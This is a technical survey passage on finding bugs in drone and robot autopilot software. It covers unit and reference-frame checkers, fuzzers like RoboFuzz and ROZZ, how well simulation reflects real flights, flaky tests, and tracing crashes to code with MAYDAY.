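Developers already adjust checks for different vehicles. According to ArduPilot's *Crash Detection*, a fixed-wing aircraft's deceleration threshold for detecting a crash must be well above what the aircraft experiences in normal flight, and higher for petrol models than for low-vibration electric ones. The submarine version of ArduPilot's *Crash Check* has no acceleration condition, and users can set it to send only a warning. ArduPilot recommends turning the check off for drones likely to have large angle errors in normal use, such as one carrying a guide wire between two mountain peaks. These adjustments are made in advance, so they can't account for every obstacle or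 gust a vehicle encounters.

One rover user could not fix the crash check by tuning it, because heavy GPS interference made the estimated speed of a stationary rover too high for the check to work. In *Rover crash checker improvement*, the user asks whether the check's speed limit should be adjustable or depend on the throttle. The user had also tried to detect a stationary rover from its inertial sensors alone but found no good rule.

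Other false alarms disappear once a setting is correct. PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* warns that the software may detect ground contact in the air if the hover throttle setting does not match the drone. battlepenguin, in *Fly away dangerous racer 250 1.9.1 px4*, reported a small racing drone whose motors cut out and restarted in flight. A reply traced the power changes to this setting. The drone needed much less throttle to hover than the software was configured for, so the software interpreted the low throttle as ground contact. Correcting the setting addresses this cause, but another reply in the thread, about adding crash detection to PX4, says it is "always a bit tricky" to avoid false positives.

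An additional measurement can help where tuning cannot. On drones with a distance sensor, PX4 now detects ground contact only if the ground is less than a metre away, which should prevent most false detections at greater heights. PX4 also requires a drone to pass through three stages, each with stricter conditions, before it counts as landed. The benefit depends on the hardware, because PX4 treats a condition as met if the sensor for it is missing.

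The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the team's view. No fixed set of limits on the same few readings is likely to suit every vehicle and situation, but correct settings and additional sensors can prevent some inconsistencies. The checks are weak because they use so little information. The team goes too far in blaming general-purpose programming languages for being unable to describe the physical world, since its virtual vehicle is itself a program.

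Humanoid robots have a similar problem with their safety filters, which alter a robot's movements to avoid collisions. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these filters fail when their parameters do not suit the task and surroundings, and that there is no general method for choosing the parameters.

### Alternatives to range checks

Choi and colleagues propose that future autopilots include a model like the virtual vehicle and compare the real vehicle with it during flight. In *Research Projects*, Choi describes an earlier system, from 2018, that uses a similar comparison to detect attacks. It derives the vehicle's normal behaviour from its physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of physics, and treats any departure from this behaviour as suspicious.

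This would give a safety check much more information than a few separate readings. A drone that bounces off a wall would quickly diverge from its model, even if its acceleration kept resetting the timer. But the software would still need a threshold for divergence, and a strong gust could exceed it. A new payload would change how the drone responds and might make the model wrong. The team has not tested the proposal as a replacement for the existing checks, so it is unclear whether it would cause fewer false alarms.

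Later research has taken other approaches. *RoboFuzz* includes a related class of bug, the cyber-physical discrepancy, among those it looks for. Sayom and Garcia start from a written safety property instead of a virtual vehicle. In their demonstration, a drone should release its parachute whenever its battery is critically low in flight, but the faulty software does so only within a certain range of altitudes. As in the crash check, an extra condition causes the software to miss an emergency.

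Their reduced model keeps only two flight modes and two quantities, battery level and altitude, so it could not reveal a check that fails because the vehicle bounced.

Their property also conflicts with the parachute policy that Kim, Ozmen and colleagues took from ArduPilot's documentation, which forbids releasing the parachute below a minimum altitude. If a drone were close to the ground with a nearly empty battery, software that followed one rule would break the other. A model of the vehicle's motion can predict how fast the drone would fall, but someone still has to decide whether opening the parachute is the right response.

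## Mismatched units, reference frames and component messages

Some faults occur when one part of the software misinterprets a number it receives from another. A variable that holds 2,000 could be a height in centimetres, a height in metres or a time in milliseconds, and the number alone does not show which. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which errors of this kind make up more than 10% of the bugs in drone autopilots, and more than 30% of these errors make the drone crash.

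### Why the compiler accepts the wrong number

ArduPilot had a function that predicted the vertical gap between a drone and an obstacle after a given time. It took the present gap in centimetres, subtracted the closing speed in metres per second times the number of seconds, and divided the result by 100 to get metres. Suppose another aircraft is 20 metres above a drone and descends towards it at 4 metres per second. After three seconds, the gap should be

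20 − 4 × 3 = 8 metres,

but the function would calculate

(2,000 − 4 × 3) / 100 = 19.88 metres.

The software would treat the other aircraft as almost as far away as before and might not avoid it.

The compiler accepts this formula because both quantities have the type `float`, which specifies how the computer stores a number but not what the number measures. The same omission allowed the failsafe bug that mixed up Fahrenheit and Celsius. MAVLink makes such mistakes easy because it gives distances in metres in more than 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others.

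Programmers can use a library that gives metres and centimetres different types, so that the compiler rejects the subtraction. *Improving our safety with a physical quantities and units library*, a paper for the C++ standards committee, argues that training alone will not prevent confusion over units. But someone has to label every variable to use such a library, and Taylor and colleagues found none in use in popular open-source autopilots.

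A number can also have the right unit and the wrong reference frame, which is the origin and set of axes from which software measures a position or direction. ArduPilot can receive a message that gives an obstacle's angle, distance and reference frame, but it ignored the frame and treated every angle as relative to the front of the drone. Suppose a sensor points to the drone's right and reports an obstacle 10 metres straight ahead, at an angle of 0 degrees. The obstacle is to the right of the drone, but ArduPilot would record it in front and might turn right to avoid it. The compiler doesn't report an error, because an angle of 0 is valid in either frame.

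Timestamps can also have different reference points. The timestamp in one MAVLink message may count from system startup or from 1 January 1970, and the receiver has to infer which from the size of the number. An ArduPilot function mixed the two reference points.

### Separate programs that exchange messages

These misunderstandings are more likely when different people write the parts of a robot's software, as they often do with the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is a framework for building robot software out of separate programs, called nodes. Like PX4's modules, nodes exchange messages by publishing and subscribing to topics. A camera node might publish images, while a second node finds obstacles in them and publishes the obstacles' positions for a third node that plans a path.

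A node can publish messages without knowing which nodes will read them, so the receiving nodes depend on shared conventions. Each topic accepts only one type of message, ROS uses metres, seconds and other standard units by default, and many messages have a field for the name of the reference frame. However, a program will still compile if a programmer puts centimetres in a field meant for metres or leaves the frame field empty.

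### Inferring units from ROS messages

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, use these conventions to check existing programs. Their static analysis tool, Phriky-units, examines code without running it. The team spent three to four days listing the units of 246 values in common ROS libraries. Phriky-units finds the variables that use these values and carries their units through the rest of the program. If the program divides metres by seconds, the variable that stores the result gets the unit metres per second. Values that are added or compared must have matching units.

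In one error they found, code for a robot called Romeo added metres to square metres when calculating the distance to a goal. Suppose a programmer types √(*x*² + *y* + *y*) instead of √(*x*² + *y*²). For *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, the result is about 4.1 metres instead of 5, which is close enough to escape notice. If *y* is −5 instead, the program has to take the square root of −1 and gets no valid number. Romeo's developers corrected their code as soon as the team asked about it.

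Phriky-units marks a report as high-confidence if it can determine every unit involved. Across 213 ROS systems, 40 of its 46 high-confidence reports were correct (87%), compared with 64 of the other 171 (37%). The tool can't infer the unit of a constant such as 10,000, which may contain a hidden conversion.

Of the 40 correct reports, 33 concern a variable that receives values with different units, which can be poor style rather than a malfunction. The team showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers, who called the code problematic in 56% of their answers, said "maybe" in 34% and said it was not problematic in 10%. One respondent objected that programmers sometimes mix units deliberately in control code.

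Phriky-units also assigns no unit to most variables that don't use a ROS library type. *Phys* (Kate, Ore and colleagues, 2018) adds hints from variable names. A name containing "speed" suggests metres per second, but programmers don't always follow naming conventions, so Phys treats the hint as 70% certain and combines it with evidence from the calculations. ADGFUZZ also relies on names, but without such probabilities.

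Phys found robot software that sent a speed in metres per second to wheel controllers that expected radians per second. If the wheels had a radius of 0.1 metres, driving at 1 metre per second would require 10 radians per second. The controllers would receive 1 instead, and the robot would move in the right direction at a tenth of the intended speed. Kate and colleagues point out that engineers often respond by raising the controller gains, which doesn't fix the error and can make the robot unstable.

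### Checking reference frames

A ROS robot can have dozens of reference frames, with axes that point in different directions. In the usual frame for a robot's body, *x* points forward, *y* left and *z* up. In a camera's optical frame, *x* points right, *y* down and *z* forward. An obstacle 5 metres in front of the camera is at (0, 0, 5) in the optical frame. If a path planner treats these as body-frame coordinates, it will place the obstacle 5 metres above the robot.

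Developers define conversions between neighbouring frames, and ROS chains them to convert between any two. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) checks these conversions by treating each frame as a type. It infers a variable's frame from frame names such as "map" or "base_link", the axis conventions for those frames, and fixed rotations in the code. It then works out which way the axes point after each rotation.

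In one mapping program, the developers converted positions from ROS axes to those of a mapping library but forgot to convert them back. PhysFrame combined the rotations and found that the camera's axes pointed right, down and forward instead of following the ROS convention of forward, left and up.

Of the tool's 190 reports on 180 projects, 154 were correct (81%). Most concern naming more than geometry, with 100 missing frame names and 29 variables whose names reverse the direction of a conversion. These faults mainly cause trouble when someone reuses the code. For incorrect conversions, the type of error in the mapping program, only 8 of 17 reports were correct.

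All nine false reports of this type came from files that describe how to start the robot. PhysFrame usually treats a quarter turn as a change of axes, but a designer may have mounted a part sideways. The rotation looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the robot can tell them apart.

### Inferring units from simulated flights

Phys and Phriky-units treat centimetres and metres as the same unit, so they would miss ArduPilot's obstacle error. They also depend on ROS conventions that ArduPilot and PX4 mostly do not follow. Taylor and colleagues' tool SA4U addresses both problems by using MAVLink's message definitions, which give the units of many fields, and by monitoring variables during a simulated flight.

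The simulator knows the vehicle's true altitude, speed and other quantities, with their units. SA4U records the autopilot's variables once a second and looks for three relationships:

- If a variable always stays close to the true altitude in metres, it probably holds metres.
- If it is always about 100 times the altitude, it probably holds centimetres.
- If the altitude eventually reaches the variable's value, the variable is probably a target altitude in the same unit.

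SA4U represents each unit by a dimension and a power of ten. A metre has a power of 0 and a centimetre a power of −2. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers, so a square centimetre has a power of −4. In the obstacle formula, speed times time is a length with power 0, while the gap is a length with power −2. Subtraction requires both quantities to have the same power, so the formula contains a contradiction. SA4U turns the whole program into such requirements and uses an automated theorem prover to look for contradictions.

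Each type also includes a frame. When a message has a field that names its frame, SA4U treats every frame as possible until the code checks that field. This exposed the error with obstacle angles, and the team's fix makes ArduPilot discard messages in unsupported frames.

The tool found 14 new bugs, four in ArduPilot and ten in PX4 and its GPS drivers. According to the paper's table, 12 involve reference frames and two confuse units of different sizes, such as milliseconds and microseconds, but according to its text, 13 involve frames. Most of the bugs span several functions. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this is because even simple tests tend to reveal errors within one function, while developers easily forget what another function expects.

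| Tool | Reports examined | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Phriky-units, high confidence | 46 | 87% |
| Phriky-units, low confidence | 171 | 37% |
| PhysFrame | 190 | 81% |
| SA4U | 32 | 63% |

SA4U's figure comes from only five randomly chosen files and counts some errors more than once. Many of the tool's mistakes start with a wrong inference about a variable, such as treating an altitude in metres as centimetres. SA4U also infers the unit a variable holds, which may differ from the one the programmer intended. If a programmer mistakenly stores centimetres in a variable throughout the code, SA4U can detect the error only where other code conflicts with that unit.

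Precision does not measure how many errors a tool misses. SA4U found five of six known bugs, but six is a small sample. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024) collects 221 bugs from seven ROS-based systems to help researchers evaluate new methods. It could support a broader comparison, although it is not limited to unit and frame bugs.

### RoboFuzz: checking what robots do with messages

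RoboFuzz looks for faults in a running robot. It changes the values in ROS messages while keeping their types valid, sends them to the robot, and records what happens. It can run a real robot and a simulated copy side by side, with the same software and messages. Three kinds of oracle decide whether the result is wrong:

- **Specifications:** The robot must obey its documentation and the limits on its hardware data sheets.
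- **Physical laws:** A robot that changes position must have a velocity other than zero, for example, and its position must be a valid number.
- **Cyber-physical discrepancy:** The real and simulated robots must behave similarly.

A discrepancy is a difference between two robots, whereas Choi and colleagues' cyber-physical inconsistency is a mismatch between one vehicle's software and its own physical state, such as a crash check that misses a collision. In one discrepancy, a simulated wheeled robot could produce more torque than the real motor. The error was in the simulation, so the real robot's software could be correct. If a crash check missed the same collision on both robots, there would be an inconsistency but no discrepancy.

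RoboFuzz chooses its next messages using signs that a robot is becoming unstable. The PX4 drone had two inertial sensors, whose readings agreed in normal flight but diverged during collisions or flips. RoboFuzz favours messages that increase this difference, or the difference between the drone's estimated position and the raw GPS reading. In 12 hours of testing PX4, it triggered nine violations with this feedback and two without it. All were instances of the same bug, so the experiment shows that feedback triggers a known bug more often, but not that it finds more kinds of bug.

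Of the 30 bugs that *RoboFuzz* reports, 13 are in ROS itself, where they can affect many robots. For example, ROS did not properly check the types of array elements, so storing −32 in an array of unsigned bytes silently turned it into 224. Another eight bugs are in PX4, and most of these are mismatches between the documentation and the code.

A bug in the wheeled TurtleBot3 shows how components can be incompatible even when each one checks its input. If an operator requests the documented top speed, the firmware lowers it slightly and converts it to a motor value of 266.37. The firmware accepts this value because its limit is 337. But the motor's limit is 265, so the motor ignores the command and the robot stays still, without any error message.

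Writing the oracles for a system took two weeks on average for someone who had to study the system first. With 21 of PGFUZZ's policies added, RoboFuzz detected 26 of the 36 PX4 violations that PGFUZZ had reported. The other ten require faults that RoboFuzz does not create, such as a loss of GPS.

### ROZZ: unusual inputs and disordered messages

*ROZZ*, by Xie, Bai and colleagues, focuses on crashes in ROS programs. Its fuzzer varies user data, configuration parameters and sensor messages together. It records the sensor messages during a normal run and changes only a few values, because completely artificial readings would be unrealistic. It also drops, repeats or reorders messages to imitate an unreliable connection.

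ROZZ guides its search by distributed branch coverage. A branch is one of the paths the code can take at a decision, such as an "if" statement. ROZZ records the branches that each node has executed and keeps an input if any node reaches a new one. Suppose a delayed laser scan sends the path planner into untested code while the motor controller runs as usual. A fuzzer that measured coverage only in the controller would discard this input, but ROZZ keeps it and generates variations of it.

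The team tested ten ROS 2 programs for navigation, localisation and mapping on a simulated robot, for 24 hours each. ROZZ found 43 bugs: 25 memory errors and 18 uncaught exceptions (errors that a program fails to handle). Developers confirmed and fixed 20 of them. The programs' official tests, run for the same time, found none.

Seven of the 20 confirmed bugs depend on timing. In one, a message with the robot's new outline arrives while another part of the path planner is still reading the old one. The program deletes the old outline before the read finishes, so the planner tries to read freed memory.

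ROZZ found 23 bugs in five of the programs, while a simpler tool that randomly changed or dropped messages found nine. ROZZ covered only about 5% more branches, so coverage alone does not explain the difference. The simpler tool did not vary user data or configuration parameters. This probably matters, because six of the confirmed bugs come from poor checks on these inputs. The team did not test the three techniques separately.

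Branch coverage worked less well in RoboFuzz's test of PX4. It reached 21% within ten minutes and then barely rose, although the drone kept showing new behavior. The same control code can produce smooth or erratic flight, depending on the values it processes. Coverage therefore suits ROZZ's search for crashes in rarely used code better than a search for erratic flight.

### What each approach can miss

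A static tool can find an error in code that no test has run. A test flight would reveal ArduPilot's obstacle error only if another aircraft approached and the tester checked how the drone responded. SA4U needs only the formula and the units of its variables. But matching units do not guarantee a meaningful calculation. Torque and energy have the same basic units, so a program that adds them would pass a unit check. The TurtleBot3 bug would pass too, because each conversion is dimensionally correct and only the limits are inconsistent.

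Running the software reveals such consequences if a test triggers them and an oracle detects them. RoboFuzz caught the TurtleBot3 bug because it compared the robot's speed with the specification. ROZZ would not have reported the bug because the program did not crash. Xie and colleagues list detecting such behavioural bugs as future work.

The home-altitude flaw that Liang and colleagues reported in 2026 is hard to find with either approach. PX4's controller and its waypoint check both use metres above sea level, so their units and frames match. They disagree because one calculated its altitude before the operator changed the home position and the other calculated it afterwards. A fuzzer could trigger the flaw by changing the home position during a mission, but it would need an oracle that detects a drone waiting at its waypoint.

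They also found that PX4 misreads a MAVLink field as a heading. SA4U could detect this bug only if the field's two meanings had different units or reference frames, whereas a language model can compare the meanings directly.

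## What a simulated flight can and cannot show

Most of the failures described so far happened to simulated vehicles. How much they reveal about real ones depends on whether real bugs also appear in simulation, whether simulated failures also occur on real vehicles, and whether the same test gives the same result twice. A simulator can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A simulator without wind, for example, may repeat a flight exactly but never show a bug triggered by gusts.

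### Whether real bugs appear in simulation

Many roboticists have assumed that bugs in robots show up only on physical machines. In 2018, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, checked this against ArduPilot's history. They identified 228 code changes made before October 2017 that fixed bugs in the software for multirotors, planes and rovers, and asked what it would take to trigger each bug:

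| Requirement | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at once | 13 |
| A particular environment, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration | 81 |

One bug can have several requirements, so the first three rows may overlap, and at least 183 bugs (80%) needed no special hardware, timing or environment. Of the ten hardware bugs, five were in code for a specific device, four affected lights or sounds, and one appeared only on a board with little memory. At least two of the environmental bugs needed a person to throw a plane into the air.

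The researchers judged that simulation could reproduce 218 of the 228 bugs, or 96%. That figure is probably too optimistic, because they judged most bugs by reading the developers' description and the fix, and ran the faulty software only in some cases. They describe three bugs that their prototype testing tool could trigger and detect. In one, a missing statement in the code made a parachute command also start a motor test, so a disarmed drone armed itself.

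The sample also favours simulation. It contains only bugs that developers had fixed, and a bug that nobody can reproduce is harder to fix. For many of the bugs, the team could not tell whether someone had found them in the field or in a simulator. The team also studied only the code specific to each type of vehicle, which leaves out ArduPilot's shared libraries, including the drivers that communicate with physical sensors.

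Later work suggests that the share depends heavily on which code researchers examine. *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software* (2021) examined 109 places where the Paparazzi autopilot keeps a value within limits. Only 64 of them (59%) could be simulated, because some of the programs needed manual radio control and the simulator lacked some sensors. Simulation also could not test 235 of IMF's 428 suspected flaws, which depended on equipment such as cameras and winches. Neither figure counts confirmed bugs, so they do not contradict the 2018 result, but they show how much of an autopilot goes beyond basic flying.

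Reproducing a known failure is also easier than finding a new one. Timperley and colleagues cite the ExoMars lander, which crashed on Mars in 2016 at a cost of about $350 million. Investigators reproduced the crash in simulation only after it had happened.

### The same ten faults in simulation and in the air

Mandrioli (2023) and two colleagues put the same ten faults into the software of a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, and tested each one in three ways:

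- **Software-in-the-loop:** The drone's compiled program ran on an emulated processor, with simulated physics. This is more detailed than ArduPilot's usual simulation, which compiles the autopilot for an ordinary computer.
- **Hardware-in-the-loop:** The program ran on the drone's real processor, while a computer simulated the physics and supplied the sensor readings.
- **Real flight:** The drone flew indoors or outdoors as normal, with nothing simulated.

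Each test was the same ten-second flight, in which the drone rose half a metre and then moved 20 centimetres sideways, first along one axis and then along the other. The team added up the squared distance between the drone and its target. The results are consistent with one sample per millisecond. A drone that never takes off is 0.5 metres too low for ten seconds and 0.2 metres off to the side for eight, so at that rate its total would be 10,000 × 0.5² + 8,000 × 0.2² = 2,820. The simulated result for a fault of this kind was 2,813.

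In the table, bold figures mark the flights that a fault disturbed.

| Fault | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 135 | 202 |
| Motor commands rounded to zero | **2,813** | **2,813** | **2,488** |
| Wrong starting position | **1,856** | **1,869** | **1,400** |
| Inconsistent rotation data | **4,758** | **4,130** | **3,954** |
| Swapped bytes in acceleration readings | **2,841** | 134 | **210,345** |
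| Swapped rotation axes | **13,464** | 134 | **272,562** |
| Slow clock | 133 | 135 | **245** |
| Motor command in the wrong format | **157** | **192** | 218 |
| Estimator timed by the wrong signal | **172,849** | 139 | 200 |
| Camera data timed by another clock | **131,575** | 136 | 202 |
| Wrong update in the estimator | 134 | 134 | 214 |

Six faults disturbed the real drone. Software-in-the-loop testing revealed five of them but also raised three false alarms. Hardware-in-the-loop testing revealed only three and raised one false alarm, even though it used the real processor. The first two faults in the table were real bugs that the manufacturer's engineers had struggled to reproduce, and both appeared in every kind of test.

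The hardware tests missed the two sensor faults because the team fed simulated readings into the program, bypassing the faulty driver code. Special equipment that sends signals through the processor's actual inputs could test that code.

Both simulations missed the slow clock because the software's clock also set the pace of the simulated physics. The fault made the clock tick 800 times a second instead of 1,000, and the simulated drone's motion slowed down with it. A real drone's motion would not slow down with its clock. Two of the false alarms also occurred because the emulator did not reproduce the processor's timing accurately enough.

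Mandrioli's team concludes that testers should use set-ups that leave out different things, instead of making each one as detailed as possible. The results support this, since each simulation either missed something the other found or added errors of its own. But the experiment covers only one drone, one manoeuvre and ten faults, most of which the team designed.

Real flights are also an imperfect reference. With unaltered software, 4 of 30 flights crashed immediately, possibly because moving parts in a sensor had stuck. Across the other 26, the drone's estimated position at a given moment varied by up to 10 centimetres, half the length of the sideways movement. The team had only the drone's own estimate of its position, with no independent measurement to check it against, so small differences between the real and simulated figures mean little.

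### Whether a simulated failure happens on a real vehicle

Three of the eight faults that disturbed the Crazyflie in software-in-the-loop tests were harmless in real flight. In other teams' work, four of six simulated failures from SaFUZZ also occurred in real flight, as did all 14 from UAVConfigFuzzer.

The source of the failure probably explains much of the difference. UAVConfigFuzzer looks for bad setpoints, which the same PX4 code computes in simulation and on a real drone. The two SaFUZZ failures that did not recur involved geofences, which SaFUZZ's developers think the simulator models poorly. Choi and colleagues' missed collisions depend on how objects bounce and slide, so their three physical tests matter more than they would for a command-handling fault.

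A failure found in simulation may be real even if it does not recur in a real flight. The flight may not have reproduced the right conditions, especially if the failure depends on a particular gust or a brief GPS error. Teams also avoid physical tests that could destroy a vehicle, so the failures they test in real flight are not a random sample of those found in simulation.

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) warn in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that simulated tests may not represent what drones meet in the field. Their tool, Surrealist, uses logs of real flights to recreate them in simulation, then makes them harder, for instance by moving obstacles. Starting from real flights makes the simulated situations more realistic, but the simulated drone may still respond differently from a real one.

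To measure that second difference, *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes comparing recordings of simulated and real flights. The comparison would show where the two diverge, but somebody would still have to improve the simulator.

### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the software. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes how this happens with a simulated rover that steers by camera. The simulator's physics and timing vary slightly, image processing slows down when the computer is busy, and messages between ROS nodes arrive with random delays. If the rover processes one image late, it steers late and its next image shows a different view, so two runs of the same test can diverge.

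If a failure occurs in 30% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* runs is 0.7ⁿ. The table compares this with a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 30% failure | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 34% | 86% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 21% |

Nine runs bring the chance of missing the more common failure below 5%. The rarer one needs 59.

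This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes such random variation from flakiness that depends on what the program was doing or had stored beforehand. The takeover fault that SaFUZZ found, for example, depended on the drone's mode when the pilot's request arrived. A test repeated with one fixed delay could therefore have failed nearly every time or almost never, and ten passes would not have ruled out the fault.

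Repeating flights also takes a lot of time. Valle and colleagues normally ran a test 30 times to check whether it reproduced a failure. When they tried 50, the search for a shorter version of one failing test could take more than 24 hours. At the 28.47 seconds per flight that Zhou and colleagues measured for PX4, running 1,000 tests 30 times each would take almost ten days. But if a binary search for a parameter's limit uses only one flight per value, a single lucky result can lead to the wrong limit.

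The rate of flakiness depends on the simulator and the task. Valle and colleagues cite work by Amini and colleagues on self-driving cars, in which one form of flakiness affected between 4% and 68% of tests, depending on the set-up. These rates may not apply to drones.

A flaky test result may or may not point to a bug in the vehicle. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, points out that the test code alone can cause flakiness. However, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* reports that PX4's obstacle avoidance sometimes took different routes around the same obstacles, and that tests with such variation showed more signs of unsteady decisions by the software. Discarding every flaky test could therefore remove some of the most informative ones.

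Simulated flights can be repeatable. Both simulated Crazyflie set-ups gave identical results for identical inputs, with the software and the physics taking turns every millisecond. This made them very slow. *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2025) reports that one ten-second flight could take up to 12 hours on the emulated processor and up to about two hours on the real one.

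Repeating a simulated flight exactly makes a failure easier to study, but it does not help to find faults that depend on timing, because every run has the same delays. To find those faults, a tester has to vary the delays deliberately, as SaFUZZ does.

### Simple and detailed simulators

ArduPilot's automatic tests use a simple simulator that comes with the autopilot. ArduPilot also lists more detailed options, such as Gazebo and the commercial flight simulator X-Plane, which work on top of the simple one. Which is better depends on the fault:

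| Kind of fault | A simple simulator may be enough for | More detail or real hardware may be necessary for |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe parameters | Speed limits that produce bad setpoints | Gains and lean limits, which depend on the vehicle and the wind |
| Logic bugs | Wrong responses to commands or mode changes | Faults involving cameras, winches or a pilot's reactions |
| Cyber-physical inconsistencies | False alarms in a gust, if the simulator includes wind | Missed collisions, which depend on how objects bounce |
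| Unit and frame errors | Wrong conversions in navigation code | Swapped axes in a sensor driver |
| Timing faults | Commands that arrive at a bad moment | A slow clock or delays on the real processor |

A more detailed simulation can let testers try a wider range of conditions. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes a simulated drone that passed its test in one wind but blew into a lake in a stronger one. The platform can vary the wind automatically to look for the point at which a drone fails. It can also check a planned flight against temporary no-fly zones, which requires a map but little physical detail.

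Detailed simulators are harder to use. *Simulation-based testing of unmanned aerial vehicles with Aerialist* calls the difficulty of setting them up a significant barrier and presents a tool that automates much of the work for PX4. Flaky tests add to the difficulty for developers who test every code change automatically, since they can make a build fail and delay a release, as *SensoDat* notes.

A model that takes little compute can also choose the tests for a detailed simulator, as in LGDFuzzer and UAVConfigFuzzer. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) does this for PX4's obstacle avoidance, where a full simulation can take several minutes. Its path simulator is about ten times faster and uses the same path planner, but it only estimates the drone's route.

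Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replace the path simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to two obstacles from their size, position and rotation. They trained and validated the network on 2,716 full simulations of one straight flight. To test another mission, they rotate and shift part of its route to match the training flight. They then use the network to pick varied obstacle layouts that look dangerous, and run those in the full simulator.

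On average, 42% of the chosen tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of random ones. The method therefore needs about 2.4 full simulations to find each dangerous test, while random selection needs about ten. At that rate, the method must find about 360 dangerous tests on new missions before it has saved as many simulations as the 2,716 run initially, so the benefit depends on reusing the network.

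Reuse worked less well for missions with different flight paths. Two obstacle layouts can look identical after rotation, but the drone may reach one of them at a different speed or while still turning from the previous leg. The network takes only the obstacles as input, so it makes the same prediction for both. As with LGDFuzzer, the full simulator never runs the dangerous tests that the network wrongly rejects.

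## Tracing a failure to its cause and testing the repair

Developers can rarely locate a bug from a crash alone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *From Control Model to Program*. A simulated quadcopter picked up a package, and its operator raised a velocity gain to maintain its speed with the heavier load. The drone flew straight north without trouble, but when it turned east at the next waypoint, it became unstable and crashed.

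The new gain was unsuitable from the start, but it did little harm on the straight leg, because a drone at constant speed has almost no velocity error for the gain to multiply. Suppose the gain should be 1 and the operator sets it to 10. An error of 0.01 metres per second then produces a correction of 0.1 metres per second squared, which hardly disturbs the drone. At the turn, the eastward speed had to rise from 0 to 5 metres per second, and the same gain would produce a correction of 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. In the simulated flight, 9,329 control cycles passed between the gain change and the first sign of instability, so a developer who read only the end of the log might blame the turn.

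Controllers also pass errors to one another. The acceleration controller accurately follows the bad reference it gets from the velocity controller, the drone leans too far, and the resulting motion disturbs the velocity controller again. By the time of the crash, several controllers may be far from their targets. An ordinary flight log records the targets and actual values but not which code ran.

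### Removing the inputs that do not matter

A failing test from a fuzzer may contain a long list of inputs, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging shortens the list by removing blocks of inputs and repeating the test. If the failure still occurs, the removed block was unnecessary. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) traces the method to the Mozilla browser, whose bug reports often contained long web pages with little relevance to the crash. The final list is "1-minimal", meaning that the failure disappears if the tester removes any one of the remaining inputs.

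Suppose a fuzzer sends eight inputs, A to H, and the vehicle leaves its route only if it receives both C and F:

| Flight | Inputs sent | Leaves its route? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E F G H | no | Keep A to D for now |
| 2 | A B C D | no | Keep E to H for now |
| 3 | C D E F G H | yes | Discard A and B |
| 4 | C D G H | no | Keep E and F for now |
| 5 | C D E F | yes | Discard G and H |
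| 6 | D E F | no | Keep C |
| 7 | C E F | yes | Discard D |
| 8 | C F | yes | Discard E |
| 9 | C | no | Keep F |
| 10 | F | no | C is still necessary |

Removing one input at a time, as PGFUZZ does, would also take about ten flights here. Removing inputs in blocks saves time when the list is long, because one flight can then eliminate hundreds of them.

A 1-minimal list is not always the shortest possible. If one command moves a drone ten metres east and another moves it back, removing only one leaves the drone in the wrong place and may prevent the failure. The failure might still occur with both removed, but a search that has reached the stage of removing single inputs does not test this.

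The method also assumes that the same inputs always give the same result. If the test is flaky, one flight per row could miss the failure, and the tester would keep inputs that don't matter. Valle and colleagues therefore repeat each run and apply a statistical check. At 30 runs per row, the ten rows above would take 300 flights.

### MAYDAY: from the flight log to the code

Knowing that C and F are necessary still leaves the developer to find out what the software did with them. MAYDAY, the tool that Kim, Kim and colleagues built for ArduPilot, connects the flight log to the code in five steps:

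1. Before the flight, it analyses the source code and builds a graph of the controllers' states, references and parameters, with links between those that depend on each other. It matches each link to the code behind it and adds logging there.
2. During the flight, the autopilot records its usual control values and the path the program takes, both numbered by control cycle.
3. After a crash, MAYDAY searches backwards through the control values for the controller that went wrong first. It uses the same two signs as RVFuzzer: a state that strays from its reference, or a reference that strays from the mission.
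4. It infers where the error entered that controller.
5. It follows the error backwards through the program log and lists the code that ran along the way.

The fourth step checks the velocity controller's state against the measured acceleration, which should give velocity when added up over time. If the two disagree, the software probably corrupted the velocity while processing sensor data. If they agree, the drone is in fact moving at that velocity, and the error came from a parameter or from the controller's own calculations. When the reference strays from the mission, MAYDAY searches for a mission command instead.

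For the package flight, the trace led back to the operator's gain change and produced 89 lines of code, including the function that passed the gain to the controller without checking its range.

The team tested MAYDAY on ten simulated accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs. For each accident, it listed between 22 and 137 lines of code, which included the bug. These lines came from between 7 and 50 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch), whereas a simpler method that analysed the source code without a record of what had run returned more than 4,000 blocks per accident.

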